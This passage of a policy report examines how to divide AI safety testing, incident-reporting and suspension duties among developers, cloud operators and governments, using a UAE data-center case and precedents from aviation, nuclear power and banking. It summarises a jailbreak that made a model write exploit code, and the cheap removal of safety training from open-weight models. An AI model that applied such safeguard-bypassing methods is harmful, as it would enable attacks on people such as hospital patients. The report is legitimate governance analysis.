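The constitutional argument is weaker in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents, and in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An Emirati tenant, or Oracle's Emirati subsidiary, would struggle to invoke either amendment. OpenAI and Oracle itself would have stronger claims because they are American companies.

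The commercial argument is just as strong in the Gulf, however. An Emirati ministry won't put its files on a machine if an American company might read them for the US government. If the routine duty covers only identity, computing use and the names of the models, the operator can truthfully tell the ministry that nobody will read its files.

### Policing competitors and large customers

Safety duties may give an operator that also develops models, such as Microsoft or Google, power over a competitor. Suppose a smaller developer rents capacity from Google and has to give Google its test reports. Google would learn the model's weaknesses and could guess its release date. It could also cite safety as a reason to suspend the developer's service for two days during the launch.

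The rule can remove much of this temptation by giving the operator only a certificate that identifies the model and confirms that it passed, while the full report goes to the regulator. Ball makes the related point that developers may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, so a third party has to pass it on. The operator should also need the regulator's approval before suspending a tenant that competes with it, though in an emergency it could act first and give its reasons within a day.

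Leniency may be the more common problem. OpenAI is a very large customer of Oracle's, and Oracle would lose a great deal of revenue by switching it off. The rule would have to set a penalty larger than that loss or let the regulator order the suspension. It should also protect the operator from being sued for obeying.

### An American company enforcing American law in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Abu Dhabi's building permit service depends on a model running on Oracle's machines, and the US government orders Oracle to suspend the model after a dangerous test result. The service would stop, and Emirati officials might learn the reason from Oracle or from the news. Even if the model really was dangerous, they would be angry that a foreign government had shut down one of their services without asking them.

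The UAE could resist an American order by requiring Oracle's Emirati subsidiary to keep the machines running, and the staff who can restart them are subject to Emirati law. It could also give the next lease to a company that isn't subject to US orders. The first American order might therefore work well but make later ones harder to enforce.

A supporter of operator duties could point out that the UAE already accepts a lot of this. G42 uses an American list when it chooses its customers, and it built its secure environment with American guidance. But the UAE accepted those terms to get chips and had a say in at least some of them, which it would not have had if the US government had sent an order straight to Oracle.

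The November rule is tougher. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or a lower export status. Such threats may be worth the damage when the aim is to keep chips from China, but they are a poor way to get incident reports because a host that feels threatened has more reason to conceal incidents.

It would be better for the UAE to put the same terms into its data center licenses, so that Oracle would also be obeying Emirati law when it suspended a tenant. Oracle should notify both governments at the same time. If a ministry depends on a model, the two governments could agree in advance to give it a short period to switch to another model before the suspension, except when people are in immediate danger.

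### Clusters without an American operator

Duties on US cloud operators would not directly cover data centers run by G42 or Humain, because neither company has an American parent to bind. If the duties applied only to American operators, tenants who disliked them could move to these host-linked companies, which would gain customers by having weaker rules.

The November rule suggests a partial answer. It places duties on a data center's owner or operator because of the chips inside, whatever the company's nationality. For example, if G42 began renting a large amount of computing power to Alibaba, G42 would need an American license. BIS could try to write a safety condition the same way, by giving operators access to chips only if they collect a test report for every frontier model they host. It would probably have to justify the condition on national security or foreign policy grounds. That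 should be possible for models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but harder for models that cause other kinds of harm.

BIS would also need a way to find out about breaches without an operator like Oracle on site to ask for records. G42's planned framework could help if it recorded which models were running as well as where the chips were. G42 would have to add a register of each model's version and test report, and somebody independent would have to check it against what the machines were running.

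BIS could ask for this register when G42's license-free access to chips comes up for renewal in April 2027.

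## Placing the duties on the model developer

The US government could place the duties on OpenAI instead of Oracle. Before releasing a frontier model anywhere, OpenAI would have to test it for dangerous abilities and fix or withhold it if the results were bad. It would also have to report serious failures after release.

If the developer carried the duties, one round of tests would cover every data center. In the hospital case, OpenAI's staff in San Francisco would have tried to make the model write attack code, probably before anyone in Abu Dhabi could use the model. If they had succeeded, they could have retrained it or built a better filter, and the copies in Abu Dhabi and Virginia would have received the same fix. Oracle and the UAE can't do any of this, because they have neither the model nor the test results.

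Most existing law on frontier models places duties on the developer. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but lets public bodies check their claims.

The main alternative is to regulate how people use models. Its supporters say this leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say their approach leaves users free. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. In the Gulf, rules on use would apply to every bank and ministry that uses a model, and hardly any of them could test one.

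But a developer also earns money by releasing its model, so how well these duties work depends largely on which tests the law requires and who checks the results.

### What the three state laws require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The three statutes do rely on these measures, and none sets a particular test that a model must pass.

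California's SB 53 was the first. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model). Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Smaller developers must publish a basic report with each new model, but the law's fines don't apply to them.

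A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", what it does about the risk and how it uses outside testers. It must summarize the results when it releases a model. The developer chooses the tests but has to follow its own framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework to run a hacking test on every new model and skipped it for one, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, but might have no case if OpenAI had promised less.

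Under the California law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight". In the hospital case, a person directs the attack, so a developer could comply with the law without testing whether its model helps people break into hospital computer systems. The big developers test for this anyway, but a rule for the Gulf should not copy the definition.

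The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses nearly the same definitions. Its fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some of the act and can write further rules, which may let it ask for more detail about testing. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them.

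Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Its governor signed the law in early July 2026, making it the first state to require one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and cover the developer's compliance, so they should reveal whether a developer skipped a test it had promised, but not necessarily whether the test was weak. Otherwise the law closely follows the other two, with the same thresholds and New York's fines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

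California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to shut down AI in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Baseline standards would make each developer's voluntary promises matter less.

The thresholds may cause problems sooner. The Center for Data Innovation warned in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a definition that is too broad would burden relatively harmless models. These thresholds seem more likely to be too narrow because, as Ansari argued, some dangerous models may need much less training. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

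### The European Union's testing duty

The European Union's AI Act regulates testing more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The company that puts such a model on the European market must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The company must also report serious incidents under the same article of the Act, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

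The act's voluntary code of practice lists cyber offense among the risks to assess, whether or not a person directs the attack. The European rules therefore fit the hospital case much better than California's do.

The fines are larger too. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The same company could be fined at most $1 million for one violation of the California law, although fines for several violations could add up.

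| Law | Who is bound | Testing duty | Largest fine | Does it reach a model trained or served abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Write, publish and follow a framework | $1 million per violation | It sets no limit on location |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
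| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, if the developer also serves Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10^25 FLOP; no revenue threshold | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Yes, if the provider offers the model in the EU |

Developers will probably not keep a separate safety program for each law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks, despite opposition from the US federal government.

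### Whether these laws reach a model in Abu Dhabi

Developer duties are easy to apply to OpenAI's ordinary models. The company offers the same model in California, New York, Europe and the UAE, so the tests it does for one place are useful in all of them. The test results are in San Francisco, so none of these governments has to send an inspector to Abu Dhabi.

Developer duties are harder to apply to a version made for a single foreign customer. Suppose OpenAI retrained a model for an Emirati ministry and offered it nowhere else. California's law would probably still apply, since it covers making a model available to any third party and OpenAI would presumably do some of the work in California. New York's would apply only if some of the work took place there. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to a version that never entered the European market, though OpenAI would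 still have tested the original. Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, so the ministry's version might need testing more than the original did.

If G42 trained a frontier model in the UAE and served it only there, the state laws would do little. Nothing in the text of California's law limits it to American companies, but courts usually presume that a state legislature did not mean to regulate conduct elsewhere. A state can set conditions on what foreign companies sell within its borders, but it can do little about a model that isn't offered there.

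Congress has not settled the matter with a federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft largely follows the state laws but adds audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. Representative Chip Roy called such preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of the preemption clause. Senator Cantwell has a separate framework. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) argued in October that any federal law should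 override state laws.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government has already used a different power over a developer, and it took effect the same day. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

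Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

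The order wasn't public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it most likely rested on a 2018 export control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a license for certain activities. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order also stretched export law to cover the mere use of a model. That was a big step for the department, which had long held that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export.

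Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and wrote that every one could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test if they had the Amazon report. If the company was right, the order made a model unavailable worldwide because of something weaker models could already do. The government never published the standard it applied, so outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted or saw a danger that Anthropic missed.

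On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress," according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often.

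Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

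The first two commitments come close to a testing duty and a reporting duty, but they have no published deadlines or fines and bind only one company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, so Anthropic knows the requirement might return if it breaks them. Anthropic wrote that such rules should be in law and apply equally to all frontier developers. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

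The location of the servers made no difference, which is the most important detail for a data center in Abu Dhabi. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost it too. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models in its UAE data centers, so if Fable 5 was among them, a customer in Dubai would have lost it along with everyone else. The US government didn't have to contact Microsoft or the UAE.

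This worked because Anthropic still controlled the model. If the model had been on a cluster run by G42, Anthropic might have had no way to switch it off. A developer should therefore have to show a regulator, before handing weights to a company linked to the host government, that it could still switch the model off afterward.

### How foreign customers reacted

Legion, a customer with offices in Canada that makes legal technology, sued the US government because its Canadian teams had lost access. It said the loss had significantly hurt its business. HSF Kramer advised companies that depend on American AI to prepare to lose it suddenly. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, presumably so that it could cut off only foreigners next time.

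That would be better for Americans but not for anyone in Abu Dhabi. A similar order to OpenAI would cut off the Emirati officials who use its models to check permits, while the American engineers in the same building would keep their access. Close partners of the United States would not be exempt. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

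A host government could respond by buying models that Washington can't switch off, most likely Chinese ones or its own. American duties on developers don't cover those models, so if Washington uses its power carelessly, it may end up with less control over what runs in the Gulf. A published standard and a short period for ministries to switch models, as with suspensions by Oracle, would help. Anthropic already has a small-scale fallback, in which requests blocked by Fable's safeguards go to its older Opus 4.8.

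### Models made in the Gulf

Duties that the US imposes on model developers work poorly when the developer is Emirati. The UAE has at least two important developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the government research center that makes the Falcon models.

G42 and TII both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Nobody can fine a company for breaking these commitments. G42 published its framework, which covers biological threats and hacking, in February 2025, but TII doesn't appear to have published one.

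The thresholds in the American laws would probably exclude both of them for now. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token in the training data. TII's Falcon 180B, from 2023, had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1/26 of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and less than half of the European one. But on the first 100 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the same team could pass the American threshold in about 23 days.

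New York's law might not cover TII even if it crosses the threshold. The law's definition of a "person" lists companies, partnerships and similar bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government research center could argue that it isn't a "person". TII could also fall short on revenue, because a lab that relies on state funding may have very little. The laws count affiliates' revenue, but a court would have to decide whether other companies owned by Abu Dhabi are TII's affiliates.

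The UAE could deal with most of this itself by making the Seoul promises a condition of every data center license. G42 and TII would have little reason to object to the content, since they have already agreed to it. The rule should cover any model above a chosen threshold, regardless of developer or revenue, and require an outside tester, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Washington can press G42 for test results when its chip approval comes up for renewal, but TII may have no renewal date if it counts as a government agency under the July export rule. EU law would also require either developer to test any model above the European threshold that it sold to customers in Germany, wherever it had trained the model.

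### Developers in other countries

A developer may also come from neither the United States nor the host country. Suppose a Chinese company offers a frontier model to customers in Dubai through Alibaba Cloud. California could claim that its law applies if the company also had customers in California, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The US government would also have no American headquarters to which it could send a 90-minute order.

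The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps their technical documents and deals with the authorities. The UAE could copy this rule and also make the representative liable for fines. A foreign developer that wanted Emirati customers would then need someone in the country from whom the government could collect those fines.

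Some developers would refuse, or would never have planned to sell in the UAE. In that case, the rule should treat whoever first offers the model commercially in the country as its developer. For the same reason, toy importers often have to answer for the safety of toys made abroad. A model's importer can't retrain it as easily as its maker could, but it can pay for a test and decide not to sell the model.

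This would annoy the UAE's technology companies, which can now offer a new Chinese model within days of its publication. Small firms would also struggle to pay for the tests. But one test report could serve every importer of the same model, so the first firm to pay for it could sell it to the others.

### Open models that somebody has changed

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the version that causes harm may not be the one the developer tested. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A tenant in Abu Dhabi could do the same to a newer model in an afternoon and use it to attack the hospital.

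California's and New York's laws would probably not treat this tenant as a frontier developer. Both require the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the tenant used almost none. The original developer reached the threshold, but it may not know the changed copy exists. New York's law also expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

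The EU's rule is clearer but has the same gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a model generally takes over the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a tenant with 300 GB300 chips would need about three and a half years to reach that threshold. Using computing power as the test makes sense for modifications that add new abilities, but not for those that remove safeguards.

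A better approach is to make the original developer test what others could do with the model. The test has to come before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. The developer would retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, measure the result, and keep the weights private if the result was too dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open model gpt-oss, which it retrained to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

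An open-source developer should answer for the model as published and for easy, predictable changes to it, such as removing its safeguards, which costs little. The developer could fairly object that it can't foresee every new ability the model will gain over the years, especially as others find better training methods and connect the model to better tools. Whoever adds a dangerous ability should therefore answer for the new version, and so should a company that offers it to customers.

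A tenant who plans to attack a hospital won't test the model or file a report, even if the rules require it. In that case, the useful duties are the developer's duty to test the model before releasing the weights and the operator's duty to record who rents the machines.

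## How aviation, nuclear power, banking and tax reporting divide similar duties

No single party can both test a model and report everything that goes wrong with it in Abu Dhabi, so a rule will have to divide the work among two governments and several companies. Aviation, nuclear power, banking and tax reporting had the same problem, and drafters can borrow from their treaties and agreements. Among AI governance writers, Trager and colleagues based their plan for certifying states partly on aviation, and Egan and Heim took their customer checks for cloud companies from banking.

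### When a plane crashes abroad

Suppose a Boeing plane, registered in Ireland and leased to a German airline, crashes in the UAE. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, determines who investigates. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, published the current edition of the annex, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, in 2024.

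The UAE must open and run the inquiry, although it can delegate all or part of it to another state that agrees. It must notify Ireland, Germany and the United States as quickly as possible, even if its information is incomplete. Each can send a representative, who may visit the site, examine the wreckage and see all relevant evidence. The American representative can bring advisers from Boeing, so the manufacturer can help without running the inquiry. Foreign investigators know to call the National Transportation Safety Board because a US regulation on FindLaw assigns it that role.

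An inquiry into the hospital attack could work similarly. The UAE would lead it, and the United States would be entitled to take part because OpenAI made the model and Oracle helps run the machines. Annex 13 also lets a state whose citizens died or were seriously injured send an expert with narrower rights, so Germany could send one if patients were hurt.

If a host hasn't noticed an incident, Annex 13 requires the state of registry or the operator's state to tell the host. With AI, most warnings will probably go the same way, from the developer's side to the host.

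The annex requires an investigating authority that is independent of the state's aviation regulator, but it can't make a government impartial. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the inquiry into its own military's actions, and the flight recorders weren't read for six months. A state can avoid this problem by delegating the investigation. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine let the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, lead the investigation. The UAE could likewise agree in advance to let an outside body investigate serious incidents at G42's clusters.

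If the host does not investigate, another of the states involved can ask to take over the investigation. If that state gets no reply within 30 days, ICAO recommends that it proceed with whatever information it has, but it gains no right to enter the site. Thirty days is too long for AI, because OpenAI's logs of past requests could be gone by then. An AI agreement should give the host only a few days to respond and require the developer and the operator to preserve their logs from the first notice.

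The comparison with aviation is weakest on location, because a crash leaves its wreckage in one place. In the hospital case, the damage is in Germany, the model is in Abu Dhabi, most of the developer's records are in California, and the attacker could be anywhere. The agreement would have to specify who leads the investigation. One option is for the United States to lead if a model's safeguards failed and the UAE if somebody broke into the data center.

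Annex 13 inquiries also exist only to prevent future accidents, and they must stay separate from any proceedings about blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. But the hospital attack is a crime, unlike most plane crashes, and the police will want the same logs as the safety investigators. ICAO's rules restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes. A similar limit on incident reports would encourage companies to be frank, but it should not protect the attacker.

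### Moving oversight from one state to another

The Chicago Convention originally made the country where a plane was registered responsible for certifying its airworthiness and its crew's licenses. This became awkward when airlines began leasing planes across borders, a situation that the aviation journalist Learmount called a "regulatory nightmare". Irish inspectors, for example, might rarely see an Irish-registered plane that flew in Asia.

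The solution was Article 83 bis, which ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) added to the treaty. The state of registry can transfer some or all of these duties to the state where the airline has its main place of business, and is then no longer responsible for them. Other states don't have to recognize the transfer until the two states register and publish their agreement or notify those other states directly.

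The UAE and the United States could make a similar agreement for data centers. For example, the US might inspect the security of Oracle's machines at Stargate UAE, and the UAE might inspect G42's own clusters. If they published the agreement, neither government could later say it had thought the other was responsible.

Unlike a plane, however, an OpenAI model can run in Abu Dhabi and Virginia at the same time. The United States couldn't sensibly give up responsibility for the model in one country while it served customers in another. The agreement should therefore transfer oversight of a named cluster, including its locks, networks and customer records, but not the duty to test the model.

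Article 83 bis also needed 98 ratifications, which took more than 15 years. An agreement between two governments would be much faster.

### The license holder at a nuclear plant

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) starts from the principle that the state with jurisdiction over a nuclear plant is responsible for its safety. That state must ban anyone from operating a plant without a license, and it must inspect plants and be able to suspend or revoke their licenses. It must also ensure that the license holder has "prime responsibility" for safety and fulfills it. The state therefore holds the company accountable for the plant and answers to other states for how it supervises the company.

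Several requirements of the Convention on Nuclear Safety would suit AI models. A nuclear plant needs a safety analysis before it can get its first operating license, and the license holder must promptly report significant incidents to the regulator. States also had to review plants that were already running when they joined the convention. An AI rule needs a similar clause because American models already serve customers in the UAE.

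The convention requires the regulator to have enough staff, money and authority, and to be effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. Sheikh Tahnoun's council would not meet this standard if it regulated Stargate.

The UAE has already built a system like this. It set up a federal nuclear regulator in 2009 and started the first of four South Korean-built reactors at Barakah in 2020. This is encouraging because the country had no earlier nuclear plants and learned to regulate a foreign design. But it had 11 years to prepare, while G42 hopes to open the first part of Stargate UAE within two years of announcing it.

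The convention has weak enforcement. Each state reports on its own safety measures, and the others review the reports at meetings no more than three years apart. A frontier model released just after one meeting would probably be out of date before the next.

A nuclear license also assumes that one company controls the plant. Several companies share control of Stargate UAE, so the UAE would need one license for offering a frontier model and another for running a large cluster. Each license would give its holder prime responsibility for a different duty.

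The larger difference is that a model is much easier to move than a reactor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and could be copied to another country in about 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the UAE refused to license a model, its developer could serve Emirati customers from Bahrain the same day. A UAE license should therefore cover any frontier model offered to customers in the country, wherever the machines are. The license still wouldn't help with a stolen copy, so preventing theft matters even more for models than for reactors.

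### Who pays after a nuclear accident

A separate treaty on compensation, the IAEA's *1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), makes only the plant's operator liable for nuclear damage. This is called channeling liability. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless or work out whether the operator, the designer or a parts supplier caused the accident, and suppliers don't risk bankruptcy by selling a part.

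The host state designates the operator and can cap the operator's liability, generally at no less than 300 million Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account), or roughly $400 million. The state can halve the operator's share if public funds cover the rest.

Channeling would work badly if a drafter just replaced "nuclear operator" with "cloud operator", because Oracle would have to pay for an attack it couldn't see, while OpenAI, which could have prevented it, would pay nothing. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent but avoids this mistake. It proposes that frontier model developers carry strict, limited and exclusive liability for catastrophic harm, with compulsory insurance.

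That is a better choice, but making the developer exclusively liable would give the cloud operator too little reason to be careful. If Oracle left a server room unlocked and somebody stole the weights of an OpenAI model, OpenAI alone would have to compensate the victims. The operator should stay liable for failures of its own security, and a company that sells access to an open model in the UAE should be liable for that model.

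The Vienna Convention excuses a nuclear operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict or hostilities. A similar exception would make sense for a missile strike on a data center in the Gulf, but drafters should exclude cyberattacks from it. Otherwise, a developer could try to avoid paying the hospital by arguing that the hackers worked for a hostile government.

### Home and host supervisors in banking

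Bank supervisors in the leading economies first divided the supervision of international banks in 1975, in an agreement called the Basel Concordat. They revised it in 1983, partly because Italy's Banco Ambrosiano had collapsed the year before. The Italian authorities had protected depositors in Italy but said they were not responsible for the bank's Luxembourg subsidiary, according to SUNS (1992), a trade news service.

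The revised version, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), has two basic principles: no foreign bank establishment should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate. The host supervises each establishment on its territory, while the home authority supervises the bank's worldwide business. A branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the home authority takes the lead in supervising its solvency. A subsidiary is a separate company, so both authorities are responsible for supervising its solvency. The host normally takes the lead in checking that branches and subsidiaries have enough cash to meet their daily obligations.

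This division suits AI quite well. The home government could make sure that the developer tests a model that runs in many countries, while the host government supervises the model's use on local machines.

The Concordat also gives each authority a backstop duty. If the host can't supervise a bank adequately, the home authority should extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from staying. If the home authority's supervision is inadequate, the host can impose conditions on the bank or, where its law allows, keep it out. However, the Concordat was only guidance, and it warned that holding companies and bank secrecy laws, both of which a bank called BCCI was already exploiting, could create gaps in supervision.

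### How BCCI avoided supervision

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1972. According to *The BCCI Affair*, a 1992 US Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, the bank operated in 73 countries and committed fraud worth billions of dollars. The report's chapter *The Regulators* explains why each supervisor left most of the bank's oversight to others.

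| Place | What BCCI had there | Why the supervisor did so little |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | A holding company and a major bank | BCCI did no banking business there |
| Cayman Islands | The charter for its other main bank | The Caymans didn't regulate the banks they licensed |
| United Kingdom | Its real headquarters | The Bank of England thought Luxembourg and the Caymans were responsible |
| United States | Branches with state charters, and banks it owned secretly | The Federal Reserve believed it had no authority over the branches, and BCCI lied about the banks |

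BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors, neither of whom could examine the whole bank. John Heimann, New York's chief bank regulator in the 1970s, noticed this when a young man with little money of his own applied to buy a local bank with BCCI's backing. He found that BCCI had no central supervisor or combined accounts, so he stopped the purchase. BCCI later used other front men to buy American banks.

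In early 1990, the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that it had found evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England tried to rescue BCCI instead of closing it. Abu Dhabi's government and royal family, which owned most of BCCI, agreed to cover its losses, and the Bank of England let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. The Bank of England also withheld information that the Federal Reserve had requested, delaying a full American investigation by about eight months.

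The Federal Reserve also pressed Abu Dhabi less hard about its own role than it pressed other shareholders, because it needed about $190 million from Abu Dhabi to support a Washington bank that BCCI secretly owned. The Bank of England finally closed BCCI on July 5, 1991, after Price Waterhouse reported worse findings and when a criminal indictment in New York looked likely.

Better supervision might not have prevented the fraud at BCCI, but it could have ended it years earlier. Kerry and Brown found that Abedi had designed the bank's structure to evade supervisors, and the Bank of England had worried about it since the 1970s. The British prime minister, John Major, blamed an enormous criminal fraud and not poor regulation, according to *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (John Major Archive, 1993), and BCCI certainly lied to its supervisors.

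An AI company could have a similar structure without any criminal intent. It might register in one country, store its weights in another and serve customers from a third, and each government could reasonably think another was in charge. The rule should name one authority for every frontier model that can see the model's test results and incident reports from every site.

After BCCI was closed, Abu Dhabi withheld essential documents and witnesses from American and British investigators. This doesn't show how Emirati officials would behave today, but an agreement shouldn't have to rely on their goodwill. For clusters that G42 runs, it could require that a sealed copy of the key logs be kept outside the UAE and opened only after a serious incident, under agreed conditions.

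### What the 1992 standards changed

The year after the closure, supervisors turned parts of the Concordat into minimum standards that they expected each other to meet. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) has four:

- A capable home authority must supervise the bank's worldwide business.
- Both the home and the host authority must agree before a bank opens abroad.
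- The home authority must be able to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
- The host can restrict or refuse a bank if any of these standards isn't met.

Two further provisions ruled out common excuses. An authority that didn't object to the Concordat's division of work for a particular bank was treated as having accepted it. A host that admitted a bank with inadequate home supervision had to take on the supervision itself.

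The second provision would be especially useful in the Gulf. If the UAE let a company offer a frontier model from a country with no testing rules, the UAE would have to make sure someone tested it. It could still buy models from any country, but it couldn't leave the testing to a foreign regulator where none existed.

Opinions differed on how much the standards achieved. In *Basle Committee Minimum Standards*, Alford (1992) argued that the standards didn't significantly improve regulation and that banks could still find gaps. Supervisors did have trouble applying them, and a working group proposed 29 remedies in a Basel Committee report (1996). The United States also had its own law, passed in 1991, which barred new foreign banks unless they were supervised on a consolidated basis at home and gave American regulators access to information.

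Host-country banking rules work because a bank usually needs a license and a local office to take deposits, so the host can refuse it entry. But an open model can be downloaded from abroad, so the host can block only the companies that run it or sell access to it.

Banking is also a poor guide to when authorities should keep problems secret. Supervisors had some reason to keep BCCI's losses quiet, since the news could have started a run on the bank. But an early warning about a dangerous model lets other hospitals defend themselves, so authorities should share it quickly while keeping the exact method of attack confidential.

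### Two routes for reporting to Washington

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 American law, makes foreign banks report accounts held by US taxpayers. A bank that refuses faces a 30% tax on certain income from the United States, as Simmons, Gopman and colleagues explain. Few international banks could afford that. But local laws such as bank secrecy rules prohibited many of them from sending the data, according to Cadwalader's *US Treasury Department Releases Model FATCA Intergovernmental Agreements*.

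The United States therefore negotiated agreements with other governments. Under Model 1, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS, according to International Tax Review's *US draws Switzerland and Japan into FATCA net*.

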